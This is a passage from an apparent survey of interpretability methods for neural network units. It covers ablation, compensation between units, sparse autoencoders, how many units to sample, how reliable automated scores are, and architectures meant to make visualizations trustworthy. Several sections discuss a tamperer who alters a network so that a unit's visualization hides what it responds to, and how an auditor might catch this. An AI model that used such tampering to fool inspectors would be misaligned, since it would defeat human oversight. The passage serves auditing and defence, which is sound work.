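That claim is about importance, and all the pictures could be accurate even if the claim is right. A unit can also have a clear picture without high class selectivity. A curve detector's picture is easy to read, but its class selectivity is probably low because objects of many classes have curves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their results might not extend to it.

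In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy can hide large effects on individual classes. They ablated units in two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a set of scene images in 365 classes. Removing an AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally large classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

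More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when ablated individually, reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes will turn up some large drops by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, each a mixture of many units. The worst drops were smaller for random directions than for single units, which suggests that individual units specialize.

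They then tested whether what a unit responds to predicts the damage from removing it. They scored how closely each unit's activations matched 1,198 visual concepts and trained a simple classifier on those scores to name the class that would suffer most from the unit's removal. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38.67% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Knowing what a unit responds to therefore helps a good deal in predicting which class depends on it. But the classifier was still wrong for about six units in ten, even though it used far more information than a single picture provides.

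The two groups' measurements are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, so an accurate picture of a selective unit is better evidence about a few classes than about the network as a whole. How much we can learn from the picture also depends on training. Dropout switches off random units during training. When they trained AlexNet with dropout on this layer, the information about each class was spread over more units, and removing any one of them did much less damage.

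A unit's importance can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating class-selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. A unit that hardly matters in the finished network may therefore have mattered earlier.

Some neurons respond to a clear pattern but are not useful to intervene on. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Restoring those neurons did not improve the model's reconstruction of the image.

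### When other units compensate

A small effect from ablation doesn't prove that a unit is unimportant. Suppose two units both detect beds, and the network recognizes a bedroom if either is active. Ablating one changes nothing, but ablating both stops the network from recognizing the bedroom. Someone who ablated them only separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy between units can make single-unit ablations misleading in this way.

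Zhou and colleagues' experiments with groups of units show how much researchers can miss by ablating only one unit. For each class, they removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten by more than 40%. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that most neurons in vision transformers were largely redundant. Performance held up when the researchers kept the most influential neurons in each layer and zeroed many of the others. A randomly chosen neuron in such a network probably matters little, even if its visualization is accurate.

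Removing one part of a network may also change how other parts behave. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer, which moves information between words, was removed, another attention layer had a larger effect on the output and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after removing single attention heads, which make up such a layer, but it was imperfect and noisy, and it varied from head to head.

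Backup components make a unit's importance harder to measure, because removing a backup may have little effect until the main component is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much more their removal matters than it did before. The method found backup heads that other researchers had already documented in one language model.

Apparent compensation may not involve any backup, though. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some components oppose others even in the intact model. Suppose unit P adds 10 to a score and unit Q subtracts 40% of whatever P adds, for a total of 6. Ablating P removes both its 10 and Q's −4, so the score falls by only 6. Q is following the same rule as before, even though it seems to have made up for part of the loss. With or without backup, the drop in the score is a poor measure of P's own contribution.

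Some evidence also comes from a vision network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed whole blocks of the network, singly and together, and compared the effects with those of equally large disturbances unrelated to what the blocks computed. Compensation depended on the content of the missing block, not just on the size of the disturbance. A block contains many units, so this result doesn't show how often compensation follows the loss of a single unit.

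### Units with a clear role

Redundancy and compensation don't make every unit replaceable. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed different groups of neurons from image classifiers and retrained the networks. The networks recovered from most removals. But when two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 lost the neurons with the top 10% of absolute weights, their accuracy fell to about 10%, chance level for ten classes, and stayed there despite retraining.

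The curve detectors in Inception V1 are the best case for studying units one by one. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves. Their visualizations show curves, as do the photographs that activate them strongly. The units respond to artificial curves at the expected angles, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When someone gradually rotates a photograph, one detector stops responding and the detector for the next angle starts.

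The other three arguments come from the units' connections. The weights from earlier units form a recognizable method for detecting curves. Later units use the detectors' outputs to find circles, spirals and other curved shapes. A version of the detectors with all its weights set by hand behaved much like the original.

Together, the arguments make a strong case that these units have a definite role, though Olah and colleagues accept that other inputs might activate them rarely or weakly. They found similar units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but say they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features.

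The visualization is only one of the seven arguments, and it supports a claim about the unit alone. To show how the network uses the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues had to examine the later units that receive the detectors' outputs. Studying one unit can therefore lead to reliable conclusions about a small part of a network, but only if the researcher also understands some of the neighbouring units.

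### Learned features in place of units

If single units mix several features, inspectors may do better to look at something else. In the pentagon example, each feature has its own direction, which is a particular combination of activations across the two units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the added networks that Yamauchi and colleagues used to replace a transformer's units, try to find such directions. For a layer's activations a, an SAE computes

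fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (a − b) + cᵢ)

â = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of learned feature i, and wᵢ and cᵢ determine when it is active. The direction dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction â, and b is a constant. Training makes â as close to a as possible while keeping most fᵢ at zero for each input. The SAE usually has many more features than the layer has units.

An SAE with five learned features could completely separate the five real features in the pentagon. Let b be zero, let each wᵢ be one row of the table of weights, and let each cᵢ be −0.31. When only feature 3 is present, the two units have activations of −0.81 and 0.59. Then f₃ is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The learned features on either side are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two are negative before the ReLU, so they are also zero. Each learned feature therefore responds to only one real feature. An inspector can visualize a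 learned feature the same way as a unit, because the search needs only a value that depends on the image.

Real SAEs don't separate features this neatly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested more than 600 SAEs of seven types, all on language models. For each sampled feature, one language model wrote an explanation of what activates it. A second model used the explanation to rank three new examples by how strongly they would activate the feature. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six.

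Zhang and Wang looked closely at dominant features, which make up the largest share of an SAE's total activation. Explanations of the most dominant quarter gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. They conclude that dominant features are less likely to have a single meaning.

The difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven types. A wrong ranking can also come from a poor explanation rather than from a feature with several meanings. But Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in artificial data where they knew the true concepts, so poor explanations are less likely to account for it. The result gives reason to doubt that the features an inspector most needs to understand will be the closest to having a single meaning.

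Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their directions dᵢ were nearly the same. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had on average 1.64 times as many redundant connections as active features overall.

In one sparse autoencoder (SAE), one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active at 316 positions in the text and the second at 57, with only 7 in common. An inspector would describe them as detectors for different things. But when Zhang and Wang added either feature's direction to the model's activations, the effects on the output were very similar. Both descriptions could therefore be accurate and still lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the two features do different jobs.

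Feature absorption can also mislead the inspector. It occurs when a feature for a general concept doesn't activate on some specific cases because other features respond to them instead. Someone who reads the general feature's top examples may think it covers every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists absorption among the known failures of SAEs, along with duplicated features, features that never activate and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start. If features change between runs, checking one SAE's features doesn't verify another's, even when both describe the same layer.

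Knowing every feature would not explain how the features work together. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference weights, roughly the connections that exist only because features overlap, as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an understanding of the whole model. In the pentagon, feature 1 adds 0.31 to the signals for features 2 and 5 before the bias removes it. An inspector who assumed that this connection was meaningful would wrongly conclude that the network uses feature 1 as evidence for features 2 and 5.

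### What the features leave out

An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations only approximately. The full activations are

a = â + e

where e is whatever the features fail to reproduce. The original network's later layers receive a, including e, so e can influence the output. But it has no feature, picture or explanation of its own. An inspector who has checked every feature in the SAE has still not checked e.

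Zhang and Wang list completeness among the conditions that a good set of features must meet, and they use the accuracy of the reconstruction to estimate it. But average accuracy can be high even when a feature is missing. Suppose an SAE for the pentagon has learned features 1, 2, 3 and 5 but not 4. When feature 4 appears alone, all four learned features are zero, so the entire activation ends up in e. If feature 4 is a hundred times rarer than each of the others, these activations make up only about 0.25% of the layer's total squared activation, so the SAE still explains about 99.75% of it.

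Audits that search for particular concepts can have a similar gap. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out that testing a model for a list of expected concepts leaves the rest of it unstudied. Their method is meant to describe every neuron and flag those that match no expected concept. This reveals some of the unexplained part, but the descriptions come from the images that activate each neuron most, so they can miss functions a neuron has only at lower activations.

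One can also run the network with â in place of a and measure the change in performance. This tests whether the later layers depend on e, which can't be determined from the size of e alone. But performance is usually an average over many inputs too, so a feature that matters on one input in ten thousand would hardly affect the result.

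## How many units must be checked, and which ones?

Checking 50 units gives a fairly good estimate of how well people can read a network's units on average, for a network of almost any size. It does much less to show that no unit has a misleading visualization, because a single misleading unit would probably be among those left unchecked.

### Estimating an average

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled 84 units from each of nine image networks, including GoogLeNet, four ResNets and two vision transformers. For each unit, 30 people chose which of two photographs activates it more strongly, the same task as in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. With natural reference images, participants were right around 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. Accuracy varied considerably between units within the same network.

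The team looked for a way to predict which units people would find hard. A unit's depth in the network made little difference, except in two networks trained on captioned images. Knowing how concentrated a unit's activation was in one part of the image, or how rarely the unit activated, didn't help either.

They picked a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, so a unit in a layer of 64 units was much more likely to be sampled than one in a layer of 2,048. The results are therefore closer to an average over layers than to an average over all units.

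Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how large such a sample needs to be. They collected judgments on 80 neurons of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and got an average score of 0.5555. Then they repeatedly drew smaller sets from the same data, with either fewer units or fewer judgments per unit:

| Reduced design | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) |
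|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.5586 | 0.0291 |
| 30 units | 0.5541 | 0.0142 |
| 60 units | 0.5552 | 0.0057 |
| 1 image per unit, 1 trial | 0.5475 | 0.0376 |
| 1 image per unit, 3 trials | 0.5484 | 0.0278 |
| 10 images per unit, 1 trial | 0.5509 | 0.0083 |

The average for 60 units was typically within about 0.006 of the average for all 80. Colin and colleagues concluded that testing more units is better than testing each unit more often, and they designed their main study that way.

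The figure of 0.006 makes 60 units look more informative than they are. As Colin and colleagues point out, the 80 units only stand in for a much larger population. Any 60 of them make up three quarters of the set, so their average can't be far from the average of the whole set. The first three spreads in the table shrink roughly as they would if no unit appeared twice in a draw, which implies that individual units' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1. For a large network, the standard error of an average over n random units is then about

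0.1 / √n

With 60 units this is 0.013, about twice the spread in the table. That is still small enough to distinguish two networks whose averages differ by 0.05, and the figure hardly depends on whether the network has 700 units or 7,000.

In the main study, Colin and colleagues tested between 545 and 1,305 features, found by sparse autoencoders, in each of six vision transformers. Participants clicked where in a new photograph they expected a feature to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four foundation models (networks trained for general use) of the same size. In a second task, participants described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task. An inspector's confidence is therefore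 a poor guide to whether they have understood a unit correctly.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the older task with two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little information about the unit. Participants should have fallen to 50%, but they got 60.0% right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer because they could still rule out a photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Part of a score of 80% may therefore come from elimination. Zimmermann and colleagues had ranked the ResNet-50 above the transformer, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline.

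### Testing every unit with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, a model tuned to match people's judgments of how similar two images are.

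For each of the two photographs q, the program computes Δ(q), the average similarity to the unit's strongly activating reference images minus the average similarity to its weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ( α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) )

Here q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more, and q⁻ is the other one. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to human answers. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

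The program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the limit of 0.82 that the team estimated from the noise in the human data. As a harder test, the team picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units much easier to read than the low-scoring ones.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about the same in every network, so most of the difference came from the worst ones. In some networks, a separate group of units scored only slightly above chance. The average alone can't show whether a network has such a group, because it is 0.85 if all the units score 0.85, but also if seven eighths of them score 0.9 and the rest score 0.5.

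These scores used photographs as the reference images, so they don't test visualizations. Unit A in the fooling circuit would probably score well, because its top photographs all show feathers. To test A's visualization, the program would have to use visualizations as the reference images, which the paper shows it can do. A's score should then fall to around 0.5, because feather photographs probably look no more like a synthetic donut than other photographs do.

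### The chance of finding a misleading unit

Suppose m of a layer's N units are misleading. An inspector picks n units at random and recognizes every misleading picture among them. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections that avoid all m misleading units.

Suppose an inspector checks 50 units in a layer of 512, the size of the ResNet-50 layer that Geirhos and colleagues altered. If ten units are misleading, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. If only one is misleading, the chance is 9.8%. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check 132 units if ten are misleading and 487 if only one is.

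With one misleading unit, the formula reduces to n/N, so the chance of finding that unit equals the share of units checked. In a network of 7,000 units, 50 checks would find it 0.7% of the time, though they would estimate the average about as well as 50 checks would in the layer of 512.

If an inspector checks 50 of the 512 units and finds no misleading pictures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 29 of the units have one. With 29, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. This limit is useful to a researcher who wants most of the pictures to be right, but not to an auditor who fears that somebody has hidden something in a single unit.

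The calculation depends on two assumptions:

- The inspector picks the units at random. If they prefer units with attractive pictures, or if a tamperer can guess which units they will pick, the formula no longer applies. It also fails if they pick a layer first, because a unit in a wide layer then has a smaller chance of selection.
- The inspector recognizes a misleading picture on checking it. If they do so only with probability q, the chance of finding a single misleading unit is q · n/N. With q = 0.8, even a check of the whole layer would miss it one time in five.

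The second assumption fails for an inspector who looks only at visualizations. A's donut looks just like one from an untampered unit, so q is close to zero, and looking at all 512 pictures helps little more than looking at 50. A careless tamperer might leave clues, such as many identical pictures. The formula is therefore useful only if "checking" a unit means comparing its picture with its response to photographs.

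A program can do a rough version of that comparison for every unit, so no sampling is needed, but it will also flag units that aren't misleading. If it flags the one misleading unit in the layer and 5% of the others, the inspector has about 27 units to check by hand instead of 487. The rate would probably be higher than 5%, because people did fairly badly with visualizations of many ordinary ResNet-50 units. But even at 40%, the inspector would have only about 205 units to check.

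### Choosing units by their effect

Random selection suits an inspector who has no particular concern. Someone who wants to know why the small classifier sometimes labels cars as dogs can check only the units that influence the dog score, because the others can't be the cause, whatever their pictures show.

Colin and colleagues selected their features by influence. For each feature i, they multiplied its activation aᵢ by the gradient of the class score y:

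cᵢ = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ

If y is a weighted sum of the activations, cᵢ is exactly how much y would fall if someone switched unit i off. Otherwise, it is an approximation. In a weighted sum, a unit with an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.8 to y, while one with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. An inspector who chose the more active unit would therefore check the less important one.

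They used one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and kept the three features that contributed most to the prediction for each photograph. That gives a good overview of a network. An inspector with a specific concern could adapt the method as follows:

1. Collect photographs for which the network gives the output in question, including its mistakes.
2. Rank the units by their contribution to that output and take the highest. Add a random sample of the others, because the ranking can miss units that matter only for other photographs, and because a tamperer can't predict a random choice.
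3. Look at each unit's visualization and write down what the unit should respond to.
4. Draw photographs from the unit's whole activation range and test the prediction on them.
5. Switch the unit off, both alone and together with units that might compensate for it, and see whether the output changes as expected.

Photographs for the fourth step should be drawn from across the unit's activation range, for example by dividing the range into ten bands and drawing ten photographs from each. A plain random draw can include too few photographs that activate the unit. If a unit is active on 1% of photographs, a hundred random ones will contain about one that activates it.

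Checking only the photographs that activate a unit most is not enough either. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared five automated methods for describing neurons, using 100 random neurons from each of two networks. Human raters marked which of 90 images per neuron contained the thing described. Descriptions based only on the most activating images were often too specific and did not fit the neuron's lower activations. Rating the 1,000 descriptions cost $720, so rating one description for each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $5,000.

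### Exploration and confirmation

The procedure follows the main practical recommendation of Geirhos and colleagues to use feature visualizations to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them. If a visualization is misleading, an inspector who uses it to explore wastes some time on a wrong hypothesis, but one who treats it as confirmation reports something false about the network.

They also recommend running their sanity check on any new visualization method. They consider the pictures useful for analysing what happens inside a network and don't want researchers to abandon them.

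Exploration can also do harm if the pictures determine which units get tested. Suppose an auditor looking for units that respond to feathers sees A's donut and skips A. They have treated the picture as sufficient evidence that A doesn't respond to feathers, which is a confirmatory use. In an audit it is therefore safer to choose units by their contribution to the output, as in the second step, and look at the pictures afterwards.

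### How reliable are automated scores?

Large language models have too many features for people to check, so researchers automate both the explanations and the tests. In the usual method, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a language model explains each feature, a test measures how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity, and the results go into an overall score. The Delphi system is about 150 times cheaper than the original version of this method.

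van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined whether a feature gets the same score when someone repeats the process. They aimed for about 250 features in each of two language models and varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation. The averages were fairly stable. For the smaller model, the mean score on a test of recognizing activating passages stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

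The scores of individual features were much less stable. The team measured this with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is how much one feature's score varies when the process is repeated. A value near 1 means that the scores reflect lasting differences between features, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor. When only the random draw of examples changed, the ICC for the same test was 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other. For two of the other three tests it was about zero.

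On three of the four tests, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Two random sets of ten from 250 features share 0.4 on average. An inspector who used such scores to decide which features to trust would be choosing almost at random, even though the average looked reliable. The team suggests repeating the scoring with several draws before relying on the scores. Comparing the explanations cannot replace this, because they stayed similar even when the scores changed.

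A stable score can still be uninformative about the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a test in which a language model sees a short passage with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. In stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, 91.3% of the activating passages had their most activating word exactly in the centre. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the central word is marked was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models (averaged over activating and non-activating passages).

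The stored results didn't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in non-activating passages were in random positions, the rule would reach 88.0%, and its lead would not be significant. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached 96.9%. Chen found no sign that the language models used the central position as a shortcut, though very few passages could have revealed such a shortcut. The scores may therefore reflect real understanding, but a high score on this test can't establish that.

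Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation and drops sharply when the explanations are shuffled among features. One commercial model met this standard on passages that Chen cut at random points. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right explanations and at 0.013 when they were shuffled. The same shuffling test would work for visualizations. If a program or a person predicts a unit's responses equally well from another unit's picture, the unit's own picture did not improve the prediction.

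Automated scores seem more dependable for images, though the tests are not directly comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues' program agreed well with people even on single units. In *Beyond Top Activations*, automatic scoring with SigLIP, a model that links images with text, ranked the description methods in the same order as the human raters. That supports using it to compare methods, but not relying on its score for a particular neuron. Even a reliable score for an explanation would not replace the ablation in the fifth step. Chen cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that an explanation can score well and still miss a unit's causal role. Van der Ben and colleagues see the two kinds of test as complementary, since explanation scores can cover millions of features, which is currently not possible with causal tests.

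### Checking everything

Checking every feature in a network, an ambition researchers call enumerative safety, would make sampling unnecessary. Elhage and colleagues hope that a complete list of features would let researchers rule out certain harmful behaviors and catch dangers nobody had thought to look for. A sample can't guarantee either, because it may leave out the dangerous feature.

Checking every unit would still miss features in superposition. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites superposition as one reason it is hard to make a network safe by listing its features. Nobody knows how many features a large network has, so an inspector cannot calculate how much of the network a sample covers.

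Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features to check, but Colin and colleagues' data suggest that the list is neither complete nor unique. Their autoencoders reproduced between 71% and 90% of the variance in the six networks' activations, so the features missed at least a tenth of it. They also trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start, and counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. Even by this lenient standard, only 50% to 84% of the features had a match. For the network with the fewest matches, an inspector who checked the whole first list would be checking features half of which have no counterpart in the second.

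This instability barely affected the averages. When Colin and colleagues kept only the features with a match, no network's score changed by more than 0.033. The same autoencoders can therefore be good enough for comparing networks but not for supporting a claim about everything a network contains.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself show that the features are the right ones or that the network uses them, according to a survey by Shi and colleagues cited in *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper on superposition. The paper also warns against relying on error rates averaged over a layer's individual operations, because a layer can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs.

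Even with a complete list of features, an inspector would still have to judge each one. An inspector who judged a million features with 99.9% accuracy would misjudge about a thousand, and a dangerous feature could be among them. Harmful behaviour might also come from a combination of features that each look harmless.

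## Can a network be built so that every unit's visualization is trustworthy?

A developer could try to build a network whose structure makes every unit's visualization reliable, instead of checking units one at a time. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this in their abstract. They see only one alternative, which is to replace activation maximization with something radically different, and they warn that a solution may take years.

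The structure would have to apply to every unit, including those nobody has looked at, and an inspector would have to be able to confirm it without relying on any visualization. A limit of ten connections per unit would meet these requirements, because a program can count connections, but a guarantee that nobody has tampered with the network would not. The structure also has to be strong enough that a unit's visualization reveals how the unit responds to other images. Most of the properties in Geirhos and colleagues' theorems are too weak for this, but the researchers acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive.

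Some proposals guarantee something about each unit. Others only make units easier to read on average, or are ideas that researchers have hardly tested.

### More linear units

If simple functions are easier to work out from their highest point, people should find units easier to interpret when they are closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1, using Zimmermann and colleagues' measurements of how well people could interpret each unit with the help of visualizations.

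Starting from each of a unit's top 20 natural images, they ran a search for 512 steps. At each step they measured the angle between the current gradient and the next one. A perfectly linear unit has the same gradient everywhere, so its angles would all be zero.

Units with smaller angles over the first few steps were easier for people to read (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation weakened when the team included later steps. A more global measure, how far the search deviated from a straight line between its first and last image, did not correlate with readability (r = 0.02, p = 0.86).

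Geirhos and colleagues call this very preliminary evidence. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the units' ranks, and the p-value is too low if the team chose the first few steps after seeing the results for every path length. Still, it is plausible that only the start of the search would matter, because the search began at a photograph and the participants had to make predictions about photographs. A unit could be nearly linear around photographs and very irregular elsewhere.

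The team suggests enforcing more linearity through regularization or the network's architecture. Regularization would probably make units more linear on average without guaranteeing that any particular unit is linear. If every unit were exactly linear, that would be easy to verify, but a deep network would then be no more capable than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. So far, the evidence for making units more linear is one modest correlation.

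### Smoother networks

Limiting each unit's Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply its output can change, is more practical because a developer can enforce the limit through the weights. If no input to a unit changes by more than some amount, the unit's weighted sum changes by at most that amount times the total of its absolute weights, and a ReLU never enlarges that change. For example, a unit with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 has a total of 1, so it can't amplify a change in its inputs. If every unit's total is at most 1, every unit in the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and an inspector can confirm this by adding up each unit's absolute weights.

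This guarantee holds for every unit, but it doesn't make the visualizations reliable. The earlier units g₁ and g₂, which weight two pixels in opposite ways, both have a total of 1. They share a visualization but respond very differently when only one pixel is white.

Adversarial training makes networks smoother less directly, and it usually makes the pictures clearer. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) reports that a very simple search on a normally trained ResNet-34 produced images like high-frequency noise, and uses adversarial training to get readable ones. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a standard one and with VGG16, running the same search from the same starting images on all three.

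Clearer visualizations can still be false, as the silent-unit method showed by giving every unit in one layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization. That network had learned to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, about 1.6% of the full range. A visualization usually differs from any photograph by far more than that, so the training has little direct influence on how the network responds to it. The training also targets the network's final answer and doesn't limit how individual units respond.

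Adversarial training therefore improves visualizations on average, as participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study confirmed, but it doesn't guarantee that any one unit's visualization can be trusted. It also reduces accuracy considerably. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified about 64% of photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for ordinary versions.

### Formulas that tie a unit to its picture

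A different approach is to change the formula that each unit computes. An ordinary weighted sum equals ‖w‖‖x‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input x and the weights w. The angle is zero when the input has exactly the same pattern as the weights. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

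With B = 1, the unit still computes a weighted sum. With a larger B, it responds much less to inputs that only partly match its weights. Its output never exceeds ‖x‖ and equals ‖x‖ only when the input matches the weights exactly.

To see how this affects visualizations, consider again a first-layer filter made of one part horizontal edge and five parts checkerboard. Its picture looks like a checkerboard, but photographs contain edges much more strongly. Suppose one image contains only the edge at a strength of 50, and another only the checkerboard at a strength of 1 (and treat the two patterns as perpendicular directions of length 1):

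| B | Response to the edge | Response to the checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

With B = 1, the filter in practice detects edges, so its picture is misleading. With B = 3, it responds more to the checkerboard, as its picture suggests. The picture is the same in all three cases, so the B-cos formula makes it more accurate by changing what the unit does.

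For a first-layer unit this amounts to a guarantee. If the search can use any image of a fixed norm, it ends at the unit's own weights, and someone who knows B can then calculate the unit's activation for every other image. (Böhle and colleagues represent each pixel by six numbers, the three colour values and 1 minus each of them. Not every pattern of weights is then a possible image, so a real search may only come close.)

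Bilinear layers allow a similar guarantee. A bilinear unit has no ReLU and multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, f(x) = (w · x)(v · x). Because ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²], the unit's activation rises with the image's match to one pattern and falls with its match to a second, perpendicular pattern. Among images of norm 1, the first pattern is the unit's best image and the second its worst, and

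f(x) = f_max · (e₁ · x)² + f_min · (e₂ · x)²

where e₁ is the best image and e₂ the worst. A viewer who knows the unit is bilinear can therefore work it out completely from the four pieces of information in Geirhos and colleagues' theory.

For example, the unit x₁x₂ has its highest activation, 0.5, at (0.71, 0.71) and its lowest, −0.5, at (0.71, −0.71). For the image (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48, which is indeed 0.6 × 0.8. (Networks often subtract an average from the pixel values, so negative inputs are possible.)

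Both guarantees weaken after the first layer, because later units take other units' activations as input, while their visualizations are made of pixels. Suppose B = 2 and one image produces activations of length 5 that point in the same direction as a later unit's weights, so the unit outputs 5. Another image of the same norm produces activations of length 10 that have a cosine of 0.8 with the weights, so the unit outputs 6.4. The search selects the second image, although its activations match the weights less well. In a stack of bilinear layers, later units also compute products of products, and these functions are too complicated to recover from two images.

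In Böhle and colleagues' ImageNet networks, each neuron has two sets of weights and passes on the larger result. If one set matches feathers and the other donuts, the neuron can respond equally strongly to both, but a single search will show only one. An inspector who knows this can visualize each set separately, at least in the first layer.

For units in any layer, B-cos networks offer an exact explanation that doesn't need a search. For a given image x, all the layers up to the unit combine into a single weighted sum of the pixels,

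f(x) = W(x) · x

so an inspector can see how much every pixel contributed to the activation. *COMIX* (2025), which builds explanations from B-cos networks and example images, describes this as the layers collapsing into a single linear operation. That is true for one image at a time, because W depends on x. With B = 2 and weights (1, 0), for instance, a unit's effective weights are (0.6, 0) for the image (0.6, 0.8), but (1, 0) for the image (1, 0).

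The explanation therefore shows exactly why a unit responded to this dog, but not how it will respond to the next one. In an audit, though, the inspector can compute it on photographs, so a tamperer can't exploit the difference between photographs and the synthetic images a search produces.

The loss in accuracy seems small. Böhle and colleagues converted versions of VGG, ResNet, Inception and DenseNet and report similar performance on ImageNet. Bilinear layers mainly appeal to researchers who want to read the weights without making pictures. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, cite work on bilinear layers by Pearce and colleagues in this context. They point out that such research usually starts from a known behaviour and looks for the weights behind it, so it doesn't describe everything a network contains.

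### Units trained to have one meaning

Pictures would also be more reliable if each unit had only one meaning to show. Elhage and colleagues tried to encourage this in language models in 2022 with the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each activation by its share of an exponential total:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

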